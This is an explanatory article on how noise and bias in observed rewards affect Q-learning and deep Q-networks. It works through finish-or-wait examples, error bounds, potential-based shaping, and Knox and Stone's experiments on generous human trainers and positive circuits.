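# Noisy and Biased Rewards in Q-Learning and Deep Q-Networks, and What Averaging Over Raters Can and Cannot Fix

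## How an agent learns action values from rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave from numerical feedback. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks one of the available actions. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to infer this from the rewards, some of which arrive long after the actions that earned them.

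The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for the reward. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process may run forever or break into episodes, such as single games, that each end in a terminal state.

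Q-learning is one of the standard ways to learn in such a process. According to Royal Holloway, it first appeared in Christopher Watkins's PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. The agent keeps a table that estimates, for every state and action, how much reward will follow, and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Methods that work this way are called "value-based". A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network.

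All of this assumes that the reward is correct, but in practice rewards are often wrong. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, point to sensors that give wrong readings when temperature or lighting changes, human instructors who give drastically different feedback, and adversaries who tamper with the signal. The true reward, r, is the one the designer intends, and the observed reward, y, is the one the agent receives. For now, we assume that they are equal.

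### Returns and action values

An agent that maximised only its next reward would never accept a small cost now for a large gain later. Reinforcement learning therefore sets it a longer-range objective, the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with each further step counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

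The designer's choice of γ changes how the agent behaves. The book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a three-cell corridor with an exit at each end, where only the bottom exit gives a reward, of 1. With γ = 0, only the last move into that exit has any value, so the agent gets no guidance anywhere else. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle cell can collect the same return whether it goes straight to the exit or up the corridor first, so the values don't favour the shorter path. With γ = 0.9, the direct move from the middle cell is worth 0.9 and the detour about 0.73, so the agent takes the shortest path.

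A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a given state is the expected return after taking that action and then following the best available policy.

For example, suppose a program has completed its task and can either hand in the work or hold on to it for another step. The first action, "finish", brings a true reward of 10 and ends the episode. The second, "wait", brings a true reward of 0 and leaves the agent in the same state, free to choose again. With γ = 0.9, finishing at once returns 10. Waiting once and then finishing returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, waiting twice first returns 8.1, and waiting forever returns 0. The action value of waiting is 9, the best return that begins with a wait. The agent's choice to finish depends on a difference of 1 between the two action values, which is small compared with either value.

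Listing every possible future works only for toy problems. The Bellman optimality equation replaces the list with a condition that ties each action value to the values one step later:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and the star marks exact values, not estimates. If the true reward is random, r(s, a) is its mean. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) explains the intuition that someone who already knew the best values at the next step would only have to pick the action with the largest sum of reward and discounted next value.

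In the finish-or-wait example, nothing follows a finish, so Q\*(finish) = 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. Waiting leads back to the same choice, so Q\*(wait) = 0 + 0.9 × max(10, Q\*(wait)). If Q\*(wait) is at most 10, the maximum is 10 and Q\*(wait) = 9, which is consistent with the assumption. If Q\*(wait) were greater than 10, the equation would become Q\*(wait) = 0.9 × Q\*(wait), but its only solution is 0, which is not greater than 10. The equations therefore have only one solution, the true values of 10 for finishing and 9 for waiting.

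The equation also has a single solution in general, provided γ is below 1. Applying the right-hand side to any two tables of action values shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Maity and Mitra (2024) point out in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* that a designer who knew every reward and probability could therefore start from any guess, apply the equation repeatedly, and approach the exact values exponentially fast. To guarantee that the worst error falls below a tenth of its starting size takes 22 passes when γ is 0.9 and 230 when it is 0.99.

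### The Q-learning update

The agent usually knows neither the rewards nor the probabilities in advance, so Q-learning uses each step of experience as a sample. The agent takes action a in state s, receives y and arrives in s′. It then forms a learning target,

T = y + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

and moves its estimate part of the way there:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ T − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far.

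Suppose the estimates in the finish-or-wait example are 6 for finishing and 4 for waiting, with α = 0.5. The agent waits and receives 0. It remains in the same state, where the best estimate is 6, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the estimate for waiting rises from 4 to 4 + 0.5 × (5.4 − 4) = 4.7. The agent then finishes and receives 10. The target is 10, so the estimate for finishing rises from 6 to 8. If the agent waits again in the next episode, the target for waiting is now 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the estimate rises to 5.95. With enough repetitions, the estimates settle at 10 for finishing and 9 for waiting.

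When an action ends the episode, the target is y alone, because a terminal state has no future rewards to add. *Reinforcement Learning* omits this rule from most of its formulas for brevity but warns that the code needs it. Without the rule, a program that treated the start of the next episode as a continuation of the last one would solve Q = 10 + 0.9Q and learn a value of 100 for finishing instead of 10.

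In the survey's corridor example, all estimates start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1. After the first episode, only the final move into the rewarded exit has a nonzero value, 1. After the second episode, the move before it has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the move before that has 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the reward one move at a time because each learning target includes the estimates for the next state. A mistaken reward spreads backwards in the same way, and Wang and colleagues warn that errors which accumulate like this could amplify over time. The target also uses the maximum of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high, an error called maximisation bias.

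An agent cannot learn about actions it never tries, so it usually takes a random action now and then, perhaps on one step in ten. Q-learning tolerates this well because its target uses the best next action whether or not the agent takes it. Its estimates therefore describe good behaviour even when the data come from exploration, an older version of the agent or another system's logs.

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the exact action values with probability 1. The proof requires bounded rewards, a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and every action to be tried infinitely often in every state. The step sizes for each entry must also have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the estimate move as far as necessary from a bad initial guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of random variation in the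 samples shrink to zero. A step size of 1/(n + 1) at the nth visit meets both conditions and makes the estimate the plain average of the initial guess and every target so far. A constant step size fails the condition on squares, and with random rewards the estimate keeps fluctuating throughout training.

### Deep Q-networks

A table is impractical when the states are, for example, screen images, because the agent almost never sees exactly the same one twice. A DQN replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs a value for each action. Mnih and colleagues trained theirs on seven Atari games, using the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels each as input, and beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the learning target. A replay memory stores past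 transitions (state, action, observed reward, next state), and training draws random batches from it so that each transition is used in many updates and runs of near-identical consecutive states do not dominate. The 2015 version of DQN added a target network, a frozen copy of the main network that supplies the next-state values in the learning target. The training program refreshes the copy at intervals and holds it fixed in between, which gives the main network a stable target to fit, as Nagarajan, White and Machado explain in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025). Without the copy, every update would also shift the target, and the estimates could grow without bound. The target network is a heuristic remedy, and the 1992 convergence proof does not extend to DQNs because it assumes a table.

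Policy-gradient methods, the main alternative, adjust the policy directly to raise the expected return, without needing to find the highest action value. A value-based agent has no separate policy and acts on its value estimates, so an error that changes which estimate is highest changes what the agent does.

### Noise and bias in the observed reward

Now drop the assumption that the agent receives the true reward. For any state and action, the observed reward splits into three parts:

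y = r(s, a) + b(s, a) + ε

The reward bias, b(s, a), is the mean observed reward for state s and action a minus the mean true reward. The reward noise, ε, is whatever remains, and by construction it averages to zero for that state and action. This split is possible whenever the means exist, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution, whose spread may vary between states.

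Averaging repeated observations reduces noise but not bias. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the observations are independent, the average of 100 of them has a standard deviation of 0.2. A bias of 1 remains 1 however many observations are averaged. In a single update, however, noise and bias of the same size have the same effect. If the agent in the first step of the worked example receives 1 for waiting when the true reward is 0, the target becomes 6.4 instead of 5.4 and the estimate moves to 5.2 instead of 4.7, whether the extra point came from noise or bias.

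The definition applies to each state and action separately. If a neural network scores the agent's behaviour and always gives the same score to the same input, its errors may look random across thousands of states, and may even average to zero over all of them. But the error for any one state and action is the same on every visit, so it is bias. If a randomly chosen rater (a person or a model that scores the agent's behaviour) handles each visit instead, the differences between raters are noise, and only their average leniency is bias.

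Errors come in several forms, and some of them mix the two parts. Here is each one applied to the finish-or-wait example, with illustrative numbers:

| Form of error | Observed reward for finishing (true: 10) | Observed reward for waiting (true: 0) | Bias, finish | Bias, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scatter | 10, give or take 2 | 0, give or take 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant leniency | 11 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
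| Error that depends on the state or action | 10 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Flipped labels | 10, but 0 one time in ten | 0, but 10 one time in ten | −1 | +1 |
| Rare extreme values | 10 | 0, but 1,000 one time in a hundred | 0 | +10 |

Random scatter is the only pure noise in the table. Much early work on noisy rewards assumed that this was the only kind of error, a restriction that Wang and colleagues set out to remove. Flipped labels look random because nobody can predict which observation will be wrong, but on average they lower high rewards and raise low ones. The size of this bias depends on the flip rate, the probability that a label of one value arrives as the other. Bias from rare extreme values is easy to miss. In the last row, the bias on waiting equals the true reward for finishing, yet about 60% of the time all the observations in a check of 50 would read 0.

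The agent cannot separate the true reward from the bias using its observed rewards alone. It sees only y, and a true reward of 0 with a bias of 1 produces the same data as a true reward of 1 with no bias. Wang and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Everitt and colleagues, that any agent can be misled without some assumption about how the rewards go wrong. The agent therefore needs outside information, such as knowledge of the error process or a second, more reliable source of scores.

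Biased rewards also don't disrupt learning in a way that would reveal the bias. Maity and Mitra consider a setting in which, with some small fixed probability, the agent's rewards at a given step come from an arbitrary other distribution. Under the usual conditions on the step size, tabular Q-learning still converges with probability 1 to the exact solution of a Bellman equation, but with the mean observed reward in place of the true reward. The proof is short because the agent is running ordinary Q-learning on a decision process that differs from the intended one only in its rewards. The proof doesn't rely on the corruption being rare, so it covers any fixed bias with bounded noise. The finish-or-wait agent will correctly solve the problem in which the reward is 10 + b(finish) for finishing and b(wait) for waiting.

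## What a systematic bias does to the learned values

In the finish-or-wait task, finishing has a true value of 10 and waiting has a true value of 9. Suppose the raters score finishing correctly but give 1.2 instead of 0 for every wait, perhaps because an agent that pauses looks careful. By the theorem of Maity and Mitra, Q-learning converges to the exact solution of the problem with those mean observed rewards. Finishing is still worth 10, but waiting once and then finishing is worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.2. After one wait the agent faces the same choice, so waiting again is better too. The value of waiting therefore satisfies Q = 1.2 + 0.9Q, which gives Q = 12. The agent waits forever and earns a true return of 0 instead of 10.

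The loss happens abruptly as the bias grows. With a bias of 0.9 on waiting, the learned values are 10 for finishing and 9.9 for waiting, so the agent finishes as it should. Once the bias exceeds 1, the gap between the two true values, the agent waits instead and loses all of the true reward.

The switch also happens quickly. If an agent starts with correct estimates and a step size of 0.5, each wait has a learning target of 10.2. Three waits move the estimate for waiting from 9 to 9.6, 9.9 and then 10.05, which makes waiting the preferred action. After that, the estimate rises slowly towards 12, closing 5% of the remaining distance with each wait. The observed return meanwhile rises from 10 to 12, so a plot of observed reward would make the agent appear to be still improving.

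More data makes the wrong answer look more certain. If the scores for waiting also have noise with a standard deviation of 2, the true reward of 0 lies six standard errors below the expected average of 100 independent scores, and sixty below that of 10,000. Adding raters doesn't help if they are all equally lenient.

Biased rewards can also make other reinforcement learning methods fail without any warning sign during training. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment with PPO, a policy-gradient method, with a constant bias in the rewards. The agent's return in the true environment declined while its policy updates stayed active, with no numerical divergence. PPO and Q-learning both fail this way because they optimise the reward they receive.

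Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, found the same kind of switch in a task with more states. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid, and the goal is the opposite corner. It receives 10 for reaching the goal and −10 for falling into either of two pits, and both outcomes end the episode. All other steps give a reward of −0.1, and γ is 0.95. Jueng then changed the pit reward, which is equivalent to adding a bias to the reward for moving into a pit. With a pit reward of +5 (a bias of 15), the best policy still leads to the goal. With a pit reward of +20 (a bias of 30), the best policy leads to a pit, and Q-learning learned to go there in all ten runs.

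An agent beside a pit on the path from the start is five moves from the goal. Continuing to the goal is worth 0.95⁴ × 10, or 8.145, minus 0.371 in discounted step penalties, which leaves 7.774. Entering the pit therefore has a higher value whenever its reward exceeds 7.774, even if that reward is less than the goal's 10.

Jueng's agent also dived into pits at +5, but because it explored too little. Biased rewards can produce the same behaviour, but in that case more exploration only helps the agent find the pit sooner, whereas it would fix the problem in Jueng's case. To tell the two causes apart, Jueng computed the best policy for the edited rewards and compared the agent's behaviour with it. This is possible in a small grid, where all the transitions are known, but much harder in a task that needs a DQN.

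### How large the damage can be

Let e be the largest absolute bias in the reward for any state and action. Two bounds depend only on e and the discount factor. They apply to the exact solution of the biased problem, which tabular Q-learning converges to.

The first bound limits the error in the action values. Let D be the largest difference between any entry in the biased solution and the matching entry in the true one. Each table satisfies a Bellman equation, so their difference at any entry has two sources. The rewards differ by at most e. The discounted next-state values differ by at most γD, because the maxima of two lists cannot differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries. Hence D ≤ e + γD, which rearranges to

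D ≤ e / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the sum e + γe + γ²e + …, which is the total discounted error when the reward is off by e in the same direction on every step forever. With e = 1.2 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 12. The error in the example is only 3, because the agent values waiting at 12 instead of 9. The error equals the bound when the bias is constant and the task never ends.

A designer usually cares more about what the agent does than about its estimates, so the second bound limits the true return that the agent gives up. It starts from a fact about fixed policies: if no reward changes by more than e, no policy's return changes by more than e/(1 − γ). This is the reward part of a standard result called the simulation lemma, which *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) states together with a second term for errors in the transition probabilities. Here the transitions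 are correct and that term is zero. Three steps then lead from the truly best policy to the learned one:

1. The true return of the best policy exceeds its observed return by at most e/(1 − γ).
2. Its observed return is no higher than that of the learned policy, because the learned policy is the best one for the observed rewards.
3. The observed return of the learned policy exceeds its true return by at most e/(1 − γ).

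Adding these up, the learned policy loses at most 2e/(1 − γ). For e = 1.2 and γ = 0.9 that is 24.

No smaller bound would hold in general. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two endless loops with true rewards of 1 and 0 per step. If the raters mark the first down by slightly more than 0.5 and the second up by the same amount, the agent picks the second. At γ = 0.9 it loses 10 in true discounted return, and the bound is only slightly above 10.

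If the raters err in only one direction, however, the bound halves. When every bias lies between 0 and e, every policy's observed return is at least its true return, so the first step adds nothing to the bound and the loss is at most e/(1 − γ). For the bias of 1.2 on waiting, the bound is 12 and the actual loss is 10. With a bias of 1.01, the bound is 10.1 and the actual loss is still 10.

How useful these bounds are depends on how often the task gives rewards. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 1/(1 − γ). A bias of at most 0.05 then lowers the return by at most 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10% of that limit for any discount factor. This guarantee is useful in a task that gives some reward on most steps, where good policies come near the limit. In finish-or-wait, the only reward is a single 10. The limit would be 100, the return from a reward of 10 on every step,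 so a loss bound of 24 is modest compared with the limit but larger than any return the agent could actually get. Relative to the achievable return, a small bias on the steps before the reward can do the most damage in tasks with one large reward at the end.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a similar-looking 1994 bound by Singh and Yee, under which an agent that acts greedily on state values that are wrong by at most ε loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). Substituting the value error e/(1 − γ) for ε gives a much looser bound than the direct argument does. For e = 1, the substituted bound, 2γe/(1 − γ)², is 180 at γ = 0.9 and 19,800 at γ = 0.99, while the direct bound is 20 and 200. The direct bound is tighter because the errors from a biased reward all come from the exact solution of a single, consistent problem, whereas Singh and Yee allow the value errors to follow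 any pattern. A DQN also has fitting errors, because its network only approximates the exact solution of the biased problem. It picks the highest of its action values directly, without looking a step ahead, so the γ in the numerator of Singh and Yee's bound drops out. If its action values are within ε of that solution, it loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) from the biased reward plus 2ε/(1 − γ) from the imperfect fit.

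### When the error is small only on average

Nobody who trains an agent on human scores knows e, because it is a maximum over every state and action, including ones that no rater has seen. A designer can, however, estimate the average error on behaviour that the agent actually produces. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove a bound based on this average in *RIME*, a method for learning rewards from unreliable human comparisons. If the learned reward differs from the true one by δ on average over the states and actions that a fixed policy encounters, then the policy's action values differ from the true ones by at most δ/(1 − γ) on average over the same states and actions.

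The proof uses the same recursion as before, with averages instead of maxima. It assumes the next state and action have the same distribution as the current ones, which holds for a policy's long-run distribution. The result looks like a direct improvement on the worst-case bound, since δ is usually far smaller than e and much easier to measure.

But it covers one fixed policy, and Q-learning changes its policy as it learns. An agent that prefers to finish but takes a random action on one step in ten, with two actions to choose from, waits on 5% of its steps. A bias of 1.2 on waiting therefore gives an average reward error of 0.06, and the average error in that policy's action values is at most 0.6. Yet an agent that learns from those same rewards will end up waiting forever. The average reward error under its own policy is then 1.2, twenty times the 0.06 that the designer measured.

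The low average error was measured only on the states and actions the policy visited. Learning shifts behaviour towards actions with high observed rewards, and some of those rewards are high because they are wrong. A small average error is therefore weak evidence about the next policy unless the check also covers actions the current policy avoids. The worst-case bound also covers those actions, so it remains useful even though e is unknown.

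### Biases that leave the best policy unchanged

Many biases, including some very large ones, do not harm the final behaviour. The table shows the effects of several on the finish-or-wait task, with γ = 0.9.

| Bias | Observed rewards (finish, wait) | Learned values (finish, wait) | Largest error in a reward | True return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 0 | 10, 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All rewards tripled | 30, 0 | 30, 27 | 20 | 0 |
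| −9 on finishing | 1, 0 | 1, 0.9 | 9 | 0 |
| +0.9 on waiting | 10, 0.9 | 10, 9.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| +1.2 on waiting | 10, 1.2 | 10, 12 | 1.2 | 10 |
| +12 on finishing, +1.2 on waiting | 22, 1.2 | 22, 21 | 12 | 0 |

**Positive scaling.** If every observed reward is c times the true one, with c > 0, every return is also scaled by c, so the best policy doesn't change. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this holds whatever the transition probabilities are. A rater who uses only the bottom half of the scale therefore does no damage if the scores stay proportional to the true rewards. Preserving only their order can change the best policy. Suppose one path gives a single reward of 9 and another gives 4 and then 4 again, worth 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 at γ = 0.9. A rater who reports square roots ranks the individual rewards correctly, but the first path is now worth 3 and the second 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, so the agent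 takes the wrong one.

If a task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every action value, so the order of the values stays the same. In a task that ends, some policies may collect the constant more times than others, so uniform leniency can change which policy is best.

**Potential-based shaping.** This is the least obvious of the three and the most useful for thinking about raters. A potential is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and the bias takes the form

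b = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a term preserves the best policy. They had deliberate additions in mind, extra rewards that a designer uses to speed up learning, but the mathematics is the same if the extra reward is a rater's habit.

This happens because the potentials cancel along the agent's path. When the agent enters a state, its reward rises by γ times that state's potential. When it leaves on the next step, its reward falls by the full potential, but this is discounted by γ because it comes one step later, so the two amounts cancel exactly. Over a whole path, only the starting state's potential remains, and the total effect is −Φ(s), whatever the agent does. The learned value of each action is therefore the true value minus Φ(s). As *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping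 from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains, the best action stays the same because this offset depends only on the state. If the potential also depended on the action, the agent would have to add it back before choosing.

In the last row of the table, for example, the working state has a potential of −12 and the terminal state has a potential of 0. Waiting then carries a bias of 0.9 × (−12) + 12 = 1.2, and finishing carries a bias of 0 + 12 = 12. Both learned values are exactly 12 above the true ones, so the agent finishes. When the 1.2 bias on waiting was the only error, the agent lost all its reward, but the same bias does no harm once finishing has a bias ten times as large.

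The potential must be zero at the terminal state because no later shaping reward can cancel a gain made on the final step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives this as the standard condition for episodic tasks. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) uses it to explain why adding a constant to every reward is safe only in tasks that never end. Adding a constant c is equivalent to using a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, and that potential is not zero where an episode ends.

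*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that potential-based shaping shifts every policy's value from a given state by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies as well as the best one. The rest of the ranking matters because, in practice, agents often stop at a policy that is good but not optimal. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, during learning, an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). A rater's bias of this form therefore has the same effect as different initial estimates, and training overcomes it in the same way.

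Even when a bias is harmless to the policy that successful training produces, training may take a long time to reach that policy. Müller and Kudenko gave Q-learning agents in a 25-by-25 grid a potential equal to the true optimal value of each state, the best guidance that any function of the state could offer. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but those whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. A designer with limited training time may therefore never reach the optimal policy.

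Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which readers can easily take too far. Any other additive bias may change the best policy in some environment. It need not do so in a particular one. The biases of −9 on finishing and +0.9 on waiting are not potential-based, and neither changes what the agent does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition for a known environment. There must be some assignment of values Ψ to the states such that

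mean observed reward + γ × mean Ψ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for the truly best actions and for no others. In the finish-or-wait task, equality for finishing forces Ψ to be 10 in the working state when the observed reward for finishing is 10. Waiting with a bias of 0.9 gives 0.9 + 9 = 9.9, which passes. With a bias of 1.2 it gives 10.2, which fails.

The agent's choice stays correct here, but only narrowly. If the true reward for finishing were 8 instead of 10, the same bias of 0.9 would make waiting forever worth 9, and the agent would never finish. Even at 10, the bias shrinks the gap between the two action values from 1 to 0.1, so a much smaller error from another source could change the agent's choice.

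Skalse and colleagues describe another error that is harmless only under the original conditions. Suppose a rater judges a risky action by its outcome, adding 2 when it turns out well and subtracting 2 when it turns out badly. If both outcomes are equally likely, the errors average to zero for that action and the learned values are correct. But if the same scoring rule is used in an environment where the good outcome comes 80% of the time, the average error is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, which is a bias. Skalse and colleagues prove that errors that cancel under one set of transition probabilities can produce any mean reward for the actions whose probabilities change. Scaling by a positive constant and shaping by a potential remain harmless after such a change, because the arguments that they are harmless don't depend on the transition probabilities.

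### Why the place of a bias matters more than its size

Harmful biases all change an agent's choice by making the total bias along a worse course of action exceed the total bias along a better one by more than the difference in their true values. A single action can produce this excess if raters favour it strongly enough. A small bias can also add up to it over many steps, most easily when the agent can go round in a loop and collect the same reward repeatedly.

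A bias on waiting does much more damage than a bias on finishing because the agent can collect the waiting bias on every step, for a discounted total of up to 1.2/(1 − 0.9) = 12, but can collect the finishing bias only once. The value of waiting also includes the discounted value of finishing later, so an error on finishing moves both estimates in the same direction. The agent would still finish at once if the raters marked finishing down by anything less than 10, or up by any amount.

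In a well-known experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts that the agent was rewarded for progress and learned to ride in circles to collect the rewards. An example with two positions, "far" and "near", illustrates the problem. Moving from far to near earns 1, and moving back earns 0. An agent that shuttles between them earns 1 on every second step, worth about 5.3 at γ = 0.9, without ever reaching the goal. If the rewards instead come from a potential of 0 for "far" and 1 for "near", moving forward earns 0.9 and moving back earns −1. The discounted total for the round trip is then 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Individual steps can still earn a positive reward, as Bahrpeyma stresses, but no loop can produce a net gain.

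*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which a slight bias produces the worst available policy. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can eventually reach an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, and then a goal state, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. It can also choose to stay in either of the first two states. The best policy, measured by average reward per step without discounting, is to keep moving.

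Suppose M is 100 and a full round takes 100 steps, 98 of them in the common state. The right policy then earns a true average of 0.99 per step. Now suppose raters score the intermediate state 5 instead of −1 because they see that it leads to the goal. An agent that stays there observes a reward of 5 on every step, while one that keeps moving observes an average of only 1.05. So the agent stays, and its true average is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can earn.

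The same error of 6 does not change the agent's choice if it falls on either of the other states. If it falls on the goal, the reward there becomes 106 and moving becomes slightly more attractive. If it falls on the common state, staying there gives a reward of 6 per step, but an agent that keeps moving is also there for 98 of every 100 steps and observes a higher average of 6.87. Measuring only the size of the raters' errors would not distinguish the three cases.

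According to Marklund and colleagues, a task is this sensitive when the states with high rewards are hard to revisit and some states with low rewards but good prospects are easy to revisit. They prove their theorem only for the three-state example, with M large enough and the agent slow enough to leave the common state, and defer a general version to future work. Both conditions are easy to recognise in ordinary tasks. The agent is rewarded once for finishing a piece of work, but it can indefinitely repeat the steps that look like progress towards it.

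Human raters are prone to this bias because they tend to judge a step by where it leads. Marklund and colleagues also study a common method that learns a reward function from people's choices between pieces of behaviour. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each piece. If the pieces are single transitions and people also consider the future value of the state where each one ends, the learned reward is that value plus a constant. An agent trained on it receives a reward for being in a promising position on every step that it stays there.

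A remedy suggested by potential-based shaping is to have raters score the change in the agent's prospects instead of their level. If a rater discounts the new position's prospects by γ before comparing them with the old, and counts prospects at the end of an episode as zero, the bias this adds cancels along every path. In Marklund and colleagues' example, a rater who scores the level rewards the agent for stopping at the intermediate state. A rater who scores the change rewards the agent for arriving there, then penalizes it slightly for every step it stays.

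## Setting the discount factor when raters are generous

People who train agents by hand usually give more praise than blame. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Even in the first quarter of training, when the agent usually performed worst, 16 of the 18 trainers rewarded it more often than they punished it. Knox and Stone also checked 46 trainers from two earlier studies, in which people taught an agent to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than blame.

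If raters inflate every reward by the same amount, the best policy stays the same in a task that never ends. In a task that ends at a goal, the agent stops collecting the extra reward once it reaches the goal, so it can learn to put off finishing.

### How praise keeps an agent from finishing

Suppose the raters in the finish-or-wait task add the same leniency, c, to every score. Finishing now brings 10 + c and ends the episode. Waiting forever brings c on every step, for a total of c/(1 − γ). Waiting is therefore better when c/(1 − γ) > 10 + c, which rearranges to

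c > 10(1 − γ)/γ

The agent waits when the raters' leniency exceeds a threshold, which falls from 10 at γ = 0.5 to about 1.1 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.1 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 any leniency is enough to make the agent wait, while at γ = 0 it never waits, however lenient the raters are.

The threshold doesn't depend on how far away the goal is. An agent n steps from the goal collects the leniency on each of those n steps whether it approaches the goal or goes round in circles. Approaching also earns the extra 10 on step n, while circling earns further praise from step n + 1 onwards. Moving the goal further away discounts both amounts by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger.

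Knox and Stone named this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). A circuit is a sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it started, and it is positive if its rewards add up to more than zero. With γ = 0.99, repeating a circuit that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50. To make finishing more attractive, the trainer would have to give the final step about 50 more reward than an ordinary step. In the experiments below, each press of the trainer's reward key was worth only 1.

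### Knox and Stone's six experiments

The agents in these experiments learned through TAMER, a framework in which a human trainer watches the agent and presses one key for +1 and another for −1. The program credits each press to the actions just before it, to allow for reaction time, and fits a model that predicts the trainer's reward for any state and action. TAMER itself picks the action with the highest predicted reward, which amounts to γ = 0.

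To test higher discount factors, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which applies the Bellman equation to every state about 40 times per step, using the latest model of the trainer's rewards. In a small task, this keeps the action values close to exact for that model. Because this rules out slow learning, if the agent still fails, the cause is probably the combination of rewards and discount factor.

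Four of the experiments used a grid of 30 cells in which the shortest path to the goal takes 19 moves. The other two used "mountain car", in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. In the continuing versions, reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start, and its return includes the rewards it receives afterwards.

| Experiment | Version | Trainers | Discount factors | Main result |
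|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, existing reward models | Episodic | 19 | 15 values from 0 to 1 | All 19 models gave the worst possible result at γ = 1, and 18 did at 0.99 |
| Grid, VI-TAMER | Episodic | 42 | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99, 1 | Full success for 10 of 10 at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9, 1 of 7 at 1 |
| Grid, VI-TAMER | Continuing | 107 | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99, 1 | Full success for 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 at 0.99, 12 of 23 at 1 |
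| Grid, mostly local updates | Both, plus continuing VI-TAMER | 59 | 0.99 | In the continuing task, local updates delayed the first arrival from step 93 to step 272 on average |
| Mountain car, existing reward models, local updates | Continuing | 19 | 15 values from 0 to 1 | Better than episodic from γ = 0.3 upwards, but poor above 0.9 |
| Grid with a failure state, both update methods | Both | 59 | 0.99 | VI-TAMER in the continuing version did best |

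Full success means reaching the goal five times within 300 steps. The counts for the episodic grid are the ones that match Knox and Stone's reported p-values.

The first experiment varied only the discount factor γ and kept the reward models fixed. At γ = 1, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode than at γ = 0 with every model, but it never reached the goal. However, the models came from people training agents at γ = 0, who might have rewarded a more far-sighted agent differently. So in the second experiment, each person trained an agent that used the discount factor being tested.

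The trainers did adapt, but usually not enough. All ten at γ = 0 gave more praise than blame, while most of those at 0.99 and 1 gave more blame. One trainer at 0.9 reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. At each discount factor, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than any that did, and the ratio separating the two groups fell as γ rose. Despite the trainers' adjustments, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who gave mostly blame. All seven without one came from trainers who gave less than 0.63 units of praise per unit of blame.

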